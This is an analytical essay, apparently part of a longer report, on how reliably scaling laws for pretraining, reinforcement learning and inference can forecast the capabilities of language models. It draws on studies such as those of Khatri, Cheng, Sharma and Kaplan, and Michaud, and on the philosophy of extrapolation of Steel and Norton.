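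A developer could test the trigger by fully assessing some models that fall below it. It should choose them beforehand, preferably with 3 to 4 times the effective compute of the last tested model, and check whether any have gained a dangerous capability that the last assessment ruled out. If ten independent models showed no such gain, the true rate of such gains could still be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. With no gains among thirty models, that limit would fall to about 10 per cent. Few developers train that many large models, and saved versions from a single run are not independent, so most of this evidence would have to come from smaller models.

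## Do the laws still apply when capability comes from reinforcement learning and inference?

The original scaling argument uses compute to predict loss, and loss to predict a score. It relies on the model being nearly finished after pretraining, the initial text-prediction phase. This used to be a fair approximation. Until around September 2024, developers of most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

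Much of a system's ability can now come from later stages. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes answers like the successful ones more likely. RL does not train the model to predict ordinary text better, so scores can rise without any fall in loss. Developers can also use more compute for inference, which means running the trained model, by letting it reason at length or try a problem many times. Tools also help, such as a program that runs the model's code and reports errors.

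Suppose the developer's target model reaches a loss of 2.13 and solves 51 per cent of the programming problems, both as forecast. It solves 64 per cent after RL, 75 per cent when it also has more time to reason, and 82 per cent when it also has a tool for running its code. The forecast was right about the pretrained model but 31 percentage points too low for the system people will use. To forecast the higher figure, the developer would have to specify the RL, the inference compute and the tools, and know how much each adds.

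### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. Epoch estimates that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Every earlier GPT model had used more compute than its predecessor. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern.

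Epoch attributes the change to new RL techniques for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer who spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new post-training gets the same performance as one who spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older post-training, about nine times as much in total.

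OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data or the compute for the necessary experiments, and that the company was under pressure from competitors.

Ranking two models' capabilities in the wrong order is worse than misjudging the gap between them. A safety rule that required new tests only when training compute grew would have allowed GPT-5 to be released without them. Effective compute could rank the two models correctly, but only after someone had measured GPT-5's performance.

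The comparison depends on estimates and on what counts as training compute. Epoch counts only the final training run, but it thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It is also unclear how to count the compute used for a larger model that generates training text for a smaller one.

GPT-5 did not meet the premise that the target model is built in the same way as the earlier models, but it does not show that scaling laws for pretraining had failed. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, drew a trend through the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models and used it to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4 with ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend implied. This is a rough check that mixes two companies' models, but it fits Epoch's account.

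Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, because RL compute was growing too fast to remain a small part of the budget. Training compute might then become a better guide to how models rank again, if RL is counted.

### What pretraining loss still predicts

Pretraining loss can remain informative if every model goes through the same RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, which let them control every stage of training. They pretrained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them on artificial examples of reasoning about moves, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Their law is

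R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here R is the share of puzzles the model solves at the first attempt, L is its pretraining loss, and C_RL is its RL compute. The function f gives R at a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref. The function g gives the gain in R from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of pretraining tokens, T.

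Models with lower pretraining loss did better after RL. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and performance after RL had a magnitude of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL compute and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Models that had seen more pretraining text also improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model they trained mainly on mathematical text.

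This is good evidence that RL builds on what a model learned in pretraining. But the law also needs RL compute as an input, and two models with equal loss can differ greatly in how much RL compute they received. Shen and colleagues tested the law by predicting each run from the others, using its measured pretraining loss. Their estimate of the best division of compute between pretraining and RL for models of up to 2 billion parameters comes from a simulation based on the fitted law, so it does not test the law at that size.

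### An S-shaped law for RL

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a law in RL compute alone. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is.

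In their largest run, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid ≈ 10,900. They report that the rest of the run closely followed the curve. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted results up to 16,000 GPU-hours and forecast up to 45,000, and again report close agreement. They show both matches in a chart but give no numerical error for either forecast. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that varied by no more than 0.015 either way, so they use a margin of 0.02.

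The test was easier than the size of the run suggests. On the fitted curve, the smaller model had already made 93 per cent of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and would have made 98 per cent by 100,000. Even if its pass rate had started at zero, the further rise on the curve would have been only about 3 percentage points. Predicting no further improvement would therefore have been wrong by at most that much, while the researchers' own margin for the ceiling is 2 points. For Scout, the same calculation gives a rise of less than 6 points.

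The run provides better evidence against a power law, the usual choice for pretraining. A power law fitted to the same results implied that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the results from before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve's stayed at 0.645.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers forecast a later stage of the same run. A developer can use this method to decide whether to continue RL on a model it already has. For a model that nobody has pretrained yet, the developer would first need to forecast A, B and C_mid. Khatri and colleagues leave the relation between RL and pretraining compute to future work.

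The ceiling, A, also depends on details of the method. In one recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. In another, letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645. Some common recipes became unstable and stopped following their curves, so this law also applies only to properly trained models. The share of answers that run past the length limit gives a warning of instability that does not depend on the law. At the usual batch size, training typically became unstable when that share reached 10 to 15 per cent.

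### Straight line or S-curve?

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

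The two laws were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. A developer could not have chosen the right law for each run by comparing how well the laws fit the early steps. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests but less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri's main test could not have revealed this weakness, because its 1,000 problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

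Cheng and colleagues also found that RL can improve a model's first attempts while reducing the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time. After RL, it solves the first 50 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average score for a single attempt rises from 5.5 to 25 per cent. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, however, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the RL-trained model would solve only the first.

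This pattern was common on the mathematics tests. On a task called BoxNet, by contrast, RL on mathematics raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. The number of attempts matters to a safety team because an attacker who can check answers automatically may be able to keep trying through a thousand failures.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's curves

The philosopher Toby Ord has used OpenAI's published charts to estimate how much RL compute improves performance. The charts show how o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored on AIME, a mathematics competition. Increasing RL compute a hundredfold raised the score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised it from about 20 to 80. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so Ord estimates that going from 20 to 80 per cent through RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute.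 A later chart that includes o3, the next model, shows a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

Ord then combines this with estimates that increasing inference compute 1,000 times helps about as much as increasing pretraining compute 100 times. He concludes that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. By that rule, tripling RL compute helps only as much as increasing pretraining compute 1.4 times. But Epoch says that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

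Ord and Epoch may disagree partly because they count different things. Ord separates the direct effect of RL from the benefit of the longer reasoning it makes possible, and attributes most of the improvement to the longer reasoning. Epoch compares the performance of finished models, which would include both effects.

Ord's millionfold figure is very uncertain. The o1 charts have no numbers on their compute axes, most of the evidence comes from one company and one kind of test, and the calculation multiplies several rough conversions. His point about how much compute RL adds is easier to establish. A tenfold increase in RL raises total compute by 9 per cent if RL starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, but makes the total 5.5 times larger if the two start equal. Early gains from RL added little to total compute because developers had been using so little RL.

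### Forecasting gains from more time on a task

For inference, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, fitted a law to AI agents that spend hours on research and engineering tasks. It gives the odds of the average score, q/(1 − q), where q runs from 0 to 1:

q/(1 − q) = e^A × (t/t₀)^κ

Here t is the time spent, t₀ is the time of the first measurement, A sets the starting score, and κ is the growth exponent. If κ is 0.5, doubling the time raises a score of 40 per cent to about 49 per cent. The researchers estimate A and κ for each model and type of task from the model's results on 29 other benchmarks.

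The researchers used ten model versions and 71 tasks in ten categories. For one of the two collections of tasks, they fitted the law to scores after 2 to 8 hours and forecast scores at 10 and 12 hours. For the other, they fitted it to the first 60 per cent of the time budget and forecast the rest. The law's typical error was 2.31 points, about a quarter less than the 3.10 points from repeating the last score in the fitting period.

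Each score records the best result so far, so it cannot fall, which makes the scores easier to forecast. Average scores kept rising even though the share of models that made progress on a task fell from 83 per cent in the first interval to 48 per cent in the last. A forecast of the average would therefore be a poor guide to whether a particular agent will eventually succeed at a particular task.

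### Gains from outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements in capability that do not come from a better base model. They describe three kinds:

- Inference gain comes from using more compute to answer. One technique for combining many attempts let a model with 4 billion parameters perform on a par with larger reasoning models such as o3-mini.
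- Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, specialised fine-tuning and ways of organising several agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software vulnerability.
- Asset gain comes from something the developer and its testers do not have, such as a government's classified data or specialised hardware.

Standard post-training, which now usually includes RL, counts as part of the model. But RL makes models better at using extra inference compute, so the gain from that compute, which is counted separately from the model, can depend on how the model was trained. Systems gains can also depend on the model. Goemans and colleagues say that simple tools may add less as models improve, while complex arrangements of agents may add more. A developer who measured a tool's benefit on small models therefore could not assume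 the same benefit for the target model.

The paper argues, without offering a formula or forecast, that developers cannot anticipate everything people will build around a model, so tests before release become less informative about what the model will be able to do. Tool-building methods can spread freely once someone has found them, and asset gains are particularly hard to estimate because outsiders cannot see the assets.

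The quality of the base model could remain the main constraint. Goemans and colleagues accept that tests of models will still matter. They suggest asking what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, which is easier to answer than what the model could do at its best. This question also suits forecasting because it specifies the inference budget and tools, which a scaling law for loss does not.

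### Shorter forecasts than for pretraining

Most of these laws have passed only short tests.

| Work | Extrapolation factor | Targets | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 2 and 2.8 | Two large runs, plus shorter ones | Mainly mathematics | Close on a chart |
| Cheng and colleagues | Nearly 2 | Two runs of one model | Mathematics, coding and planning | Reliable mainly in mathematics |
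| Shen and colleagues | Not tested on larger runs | Existing runs, left out in turn | Chess puzzles | Good when the loss is known |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1.5 and 1.7 | Ten model versions | 71 tasks in ten categories | 2.31 points |

Marin's Delphi forecast extrapolated pretraining loss by a factor of 300, and OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast by about 10,000. Both predicted results for new, larger models, whereas Khatri, Cheng and Zheng predicted later stages of RL runs already under way. Developers need to forecast RL much further ahead than that, since RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3 alone, according to Khatri and colleagues.

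The new laws forecast task performance directly, which is an important advantage. Zheng's tasks are also more varied and closer to real work than most of the multiple-choice tests used with pretraining laws. A forecast that is off by 2 points on such tasks may be more useful to a safety team than a very accurate forecast of loss. But the team would also want to know how accurate the forecasts are for a model that has not yet been trained, and none of these studies tested that at a larger scale.

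### Can a trend over time do the same job?

Others think these problems matter little for forecasting overall progress. They extrapolate indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model. They argue that the best scores have kept rising fairly regularly while developers moved from larger pretraining runs to RL and inference. If so, a forecaster could extend the trend to next year without knowing which method will produce the improvement.

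A plausible reason for this regularity is that when one way of improving models becomes expensive, developers can move their compute and researchers to another. Epoch says, for example, that companies concentrated on post-training because a small amount of extra compute brought large gains.

A trend over time nevertheless relies on a different bridge principle from a law in compute. The compute law assumes that models built in a certain way will keep following a curve as they get larger. For a time trend to hold, the industry must keep finding improvements at about the same rate, which depends on investment, hardware, research and competition. If a developer postpones a planned training run by a year without changing anything else, the forecast from the compute law stays the same, but the time trend gives a higher score for the later date.

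The two principles have already led to different answers. Epoch says that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. On the developer's curve, tripling the compute lowers the reducible loss by only about 10 per cent. Over the same period, the compute of the largest training runs grew about fivefold each year, or 56-fold in total, but the largest models were not always the best. A steady rise in the best scores would therefore be evidence for the time trend, but not for a scaling law based on training compute.

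Forecasts from a time trend are easy to register and check because new models appear every few months. They can help a government estimate when the best systems might reach a given level of general capability. They are less useful to a developer assessing a particular model, because the trend describes whichever model is best on a given date. An overall index can also rise smoothly while one ability jumps and another declines. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved some skills outside mathematics and damaged others.

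## Would knowing why scaling laws hold strengthen the inference?

Scaling laws are regularities that researchers have observed but not fully explained. If a developer knew why loss follows a power law, they might be able to tell whether the curve will continue as far as the target model. But an explanation helps only if it depends on facts that the developer can check before training that model.

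### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel examined a similar difficulty in *Across the Boundaries*, his 2008 book on extrapolation in biology and social science. Toxicologists often test a chemical on rats because they cannot ethically test it on people. But to know that rats are a good guide to humans, they seem to need to know already how the chemical affects humans, in which case they would not need the rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Developers face it too, because the best evidence that small models are a good guide to the target would be the target's own results.

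One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that the two cases are alike unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott objects that this makes an extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about the two cases. Someone who trusts a loss curve only because nobody has given a reason for it to break is using simple induction.

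Steel proposes comparing mechanisms only at the stages where the two cases are likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers compared how rats, mice and humans break them down. The first stage was similar in all three, but in the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Rats were therefore the better guide to humans, and the researchers didn't need to follow the whole process in humans to learn this. Steel also recommends looking at late stages, because an important difference earlier in the process should show up there.

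For scaling laws, the equivalent would be to check where a large training run is likely to differ from a small one. A developer can, for example, train the full-size model for a few hundred steps to look for numerical faults, and inspect the training text for repeated pages or new sources. It is much harder to check whether the extra parameters of a large model will learn the same kind of thing as the parameters of a small one.

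Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains that Steel's method worked so well for aflatoxins because people had already eaten contaminated food and some had developed liver cancer. Researchers wanted to know whether aflatoxin was responsible, since many of these people also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Predicting the effect of something that has not yet happened is harder. For example, free bed nets reduce malaria only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people might use them for fishing instead. Data from a village that has never had the nets cannot show how people there would use them. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process, such as the insecticide's effect on local mosquitoes, and asking the villagers what they would do. A developer can test parts of a training run, but cannot learn about the rest by asking anyone.

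### Finer and finer cells

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, explain the power law by geometry. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but if the face only turns and nods, two numbers are enough to describe every picture in the series. The pictures then have an intrinsic dimension, d, of 2. Sharma and Kaplan propose that a neural network finds the limited number of ways in which its data vary (the "data manifold"), and that a larger network divides this space into smaller cells:

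1. Dividing a space of d dimensions into cells of side s takes about s⁻ᵈ cells. With N parameters, s therefore shrinks as N^(−1/d).
2. Within each cell, the network uses a straight-line approximation, whose error is proportional to s².
3. The loss is proportional to the square of this error, or s⁴, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

The exponent is therefore about 4/d. Halving the side length of the cells takes 2ᵈ times as many parameters, which, when d is large, would explain why the curve stays smooth over such a wide range of model sizes.

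To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks to imitate "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' internal representations, without using the losses. The estimates closely matched 4 divided by the measured exponent. The match was also good for a simple image classifier.

The theory allows for a bend if the data also vary slightly in some further direction. That direction doesn't affect small models, because their cells are wider than the variation, but large models eventually have to divide it as well, which raises d and makes the curve shallower. Suppose d is 50, the data have a width of 1 in each of these directions, and each cell takes one parameter. A further direction with a width of 0.7 would start to matter at about 56 million parameters, and one with a width of 0.6 at about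 120 billion. A developer would have to measure the width very precisely to know whether the bend came before the target.

Sharma and Kaplan also predicted that all models on the same power law would have the same d. In their experiments, d rose by only about 10 per cent from the smallest student to the largest. Measuring d across model sizes is probably the closest existing equivalent of Steel's comparison. If d rose steadily through a series of small models, the developer would have a warning. A constant d would offer only limited reassurance, because every model in the series might be too small to detect the narrow direction.

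### When one resource runs short

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extend this account to the amount of training data, D, and add a second source of error. If a network has more parameters than it needs, its loss depends on how finely the training examples cover the space. They call this resolution-limited scaling, and its exponent depends on the dataset. If the developer keeps adding training examples while the network stays small, the remaining avoidable error comes from the chance selection of examples. In this case, which they call variance-limited scaling, the gap between the loss and the network's own limit shrinks in proportion to 1/D, whatever the dataset. Doubling the data therefore halves the gap, whereas with a resolution-limited exponent of 0.1 it would reduce the loss by only 7 per cent.

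The same two patterns occur when the developer varies model size, which makes four regimes in all. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling are both present at once, so they are not different regimes. In the simple models it analyses, the exponent for the scarcer resource always depends on the data, and the exponent for the more plentiful one is 1.

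This account predicts a bend in the curve when a developer runs out of text but keeps enlarging the model. Suppose a developer has 30 trillion tokens and uses 20 for each parameter. The text runs out at 1.5 trillion parameters, or about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the curve starts to level off beyond that. The Chinchilla formula also implies a plateau, so the developer could predict this bend without the theory. It is the easiest of the predicted bends to plan for, because the developer can count the text beforehand.

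Bahri and colleagues also found that switching to a different set of images or adding noise strongly affected the exponent, while merging image categories into broader ones did not. If language models behave similarly, a new mixture of training text could change the slope of the loss curve as well as its height.

### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. In this model, a network has either learned a skill or not, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. The kth skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). The reducible loss of a network that knows the first n skills depends on the total frequency of the rest, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes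 up the same number of parameters, reducible loss falls as N^(−α), where N is the network's number of parameters.

The theory was tested on an artificial set of 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly at some scale, but the average loss fell smoothly. The theory could therefore explain how loss can be predictable while particular abilities appear abruptly.

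It also implies a bend that the average loss of small runs could not reveal. Suppose the text requires only K skills. The reducible loss is then proportional to n^(−α) − K^(−α) until the network has learned all K, when the loss reaches zero and the curve stops falling. Because K^(−α) is a constant, a power law with a floor would fit the small runs perfectly well, though the fitted floor would be too low.

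To find K, someone would have to count the skills the text requires. Michaud and colleagues looked for skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which changes to a model's parameters would improve each prediction. They used the smallest Pythia model, and only tokens it already predicted correctly and with confidence. This method cannot find skills the model lacks, so someone would have to train the target before using the method to list its skills, which is the extrapolator's circle again.

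Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers might forecast when a capability will appear by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. But some skills may depend on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model as an alternative, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If a common skill has to wait for a rare one, a forecast based only on the common skill's frequency will be too early.

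### Predictions about language models

The geometric account and the skill account may both be partly right. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) combines them by treating data as clusters of examples that call for the same behaviour. Many separate clusters act like Michaud's skills, while the geometric account applies when one cluster dominates. Brill tested the theory only on artificial data, but the theory also makes a prediction for language models.

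| Account | Quantity | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | Intrinsic dimension of text | About 53 | At least 90 |
| Michaud and colleagues | Slope of skill frequencies | −1.08 | −1.24 |
| Michaud and colleagues | Exponent for training text | 0.25 or 0.26 | 0.28 or 0.37 |
| Brill | Exponent for training text | 0.50 | 0.28 or 0.37 |

In the last two rows, 0.28 is DeepMind's Chinchilla exponent and 0.37 is the re-estimate by Besiroglu and colleagues.

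None of these comparisons is a severe test. Sharma and Kaplan allow the exponent to be larger than 4/d when the data have a simple structure, so a measured dimension above 53 is consistent with their theory. Their way of measuring d is also less reliable above about 20. The figure of 53 comes from an exponent of 0.076, which OpenAI's researchers obtained without including an irreducible loss. DeepMind's exponent of 0.34 would give a dimension of about 12, which would also be consistent with the theory.

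Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in their measured slope at 0.2 or more, so the slope is compatible with values of α from 0.04 to 0.44. A tenfold increase in model size would lower the reducible loss by 9 per cent at the low end of this range and by 64 per cent at the high end. They also excluded the largest Pythia model they evaluated from the fit that gave the predicted slope, because it did not follow the trend. They could not determine from the theory whether the trend really bends at that point or the model was badly trained. Their predicted exponent for training text is close to DeepMind's value but well below the re-estimate. *Physics of Skill Learning* similarly reports that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

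More recent experiments weaken the case for any theory that requires a power law in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers to predict a random walk on a network of about 8,000 randomly connected points. Neither the network nor the walk contained a power law, but the loss still followed one. The power law's squared error was about 7 times smaller than an exponential curve's when they varied model size, and 24 times smaller when they varied the amount of data.

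This makes a power law in loss poor evidence for power-law skills, though the skill account could still be right, since different kinds of data might produce power laws for different reasons. When Barkeshli and colleagues also trained models on increasingly simplified language, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. A good theory of language models would therefore have to explain the exponents as well as the shape of the curve. According to *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), it is unclear how the existing theories carry over to large language models.

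### Norton's material theory

The philosopher John Norton has argued since 2003 that no universal rule makes an inductive inference a good one. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all samples do, because bismuth is a chemical element and samples of an element generally have the same melting point. An inference of the same form fails for samples of wax that melt at 91°C, because there are many kinds of wax. Norton's material theory of induction holds that facts about the subject matter justify an inference and determine how far we can extend it.

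On this view, "power laws extrapolate well" is no better a general rule than "samples resemble one another". A developer has to name the facts that justify this particular extrapolation. One might be that there is enough text to train the target model, which would remove one reason to expect the curve to bend. Others might be that the text has the same intrinsic dimension at a finer scale, or that rare skills follow the same pattern of frequencies as common ones. These would justify much more, but nobody has established them.

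One objection is that each licensing fact needs an induction to support it. The skill account, for example, explains a power law in loss by a power law in the frequency of skills, but we then have to extrapolate the second power law. Norton accepts that licensing facts need inductive support, but holds that other facts can provide it without an underlying universal rule.

Replacing one extrapolation with another helps a developer if the new one is easier to check. Word frequencies, for example, also roughly follow a power law, and anyone with the target model's training text can count all its words before training begins. If researchers could count skills in the same way, they could look for the point where the power law ends without training a large model. That would be a way out of the extrapolator's circle, but no existing method can count skills this way.

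### Relying on the record

Many engineers would say they do not need an explanation if the forecasts keep succeeding. *From Approximation to Emergence* comes close to this view. It judges a scaling law by whether it predicts held-out runs at the scale where people will make decisions, and warns that fitting a power law does not identify the mechanism behind it. Relying on a record has good precedents. Sailors, for example, used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides.

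But only a long record supports much confidence. Three successes without a failure, like those Marin has reported for its completed runs, are compatible at the 95 per cent confidence level with a true failure rate as high as 63 per cent. After 20 successes without a failure, the limit would still be 14 per cent. These figures also assume that the runs are independent and that the next run is of the same kind. A developer's largest model is always outside the range of the record, unlike tides, which return to heights people have seen before.

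An explanation could help the developer judge whether the next training run is like the earlier ones. If Bahri's account is right, ten successful forecasts for models trained with plenty of text are weak evidence about an eleventh model that will run short of text. Without some idea of why the earlier forecasts succeeded, the developer cannot tell whether the shortage matters more than a change in the model's design.

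A plausible explanation can also be wrong. Hoffmann and his colleagues, for example, wrongly attributed Kaplan's exponent to learning-rate decay. At present, successful forecasts are better evidence for extrapolating a loss curve than any of these theories. The theories are still useful for designing tests, because they suggest specific ways the curve could fail. A developer who takes the skill account seriously, for instance, would register the loss expected if the curve suddenly flattened, alongside the main forecast. A Bayesian could also use the theories to set a prior probability for a break.

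### "Fits" or "laws"?

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) suggest that some scaling laws may be more precisely called "fits". They are referring to formulas for particular tasks, where performance can change direction and researchers may need extra constants to describe it. Each added constant makes it riskier to read meaning into the formula. Their suggestion applies less well to loss curves, which have a simpler form and a better forecasting record, although they also find no robust explanation of why scaling works.

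Stumpf and Porter (2012) proposed that a power law is scientifically useful only if it extrapolates over at least two orders of magnitude. OpenAI's GPT-4 loss forecast and Marin's Delphi forecast meet this standard, but the tests of reinforcement learning curves fall far short of it. Extrapolating that far doesn't guarantee a good forecast, however. Bhagia's model ladder extrapolated far enough for its larger target and still gave a poor forecast for ARC-Challenge.

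Whether we call a scaling relation a "law" or a "fit" matters because people expect a law to hold in untried cases, while a fit only describes the runs that produced it. Norton's theory suggests that the right word depends on more than the formula. The same loss curve could deserve to be called a law when a developer has plenty of text and keeps to a tested recipe, but only a fit when both of those conditions are about to change.
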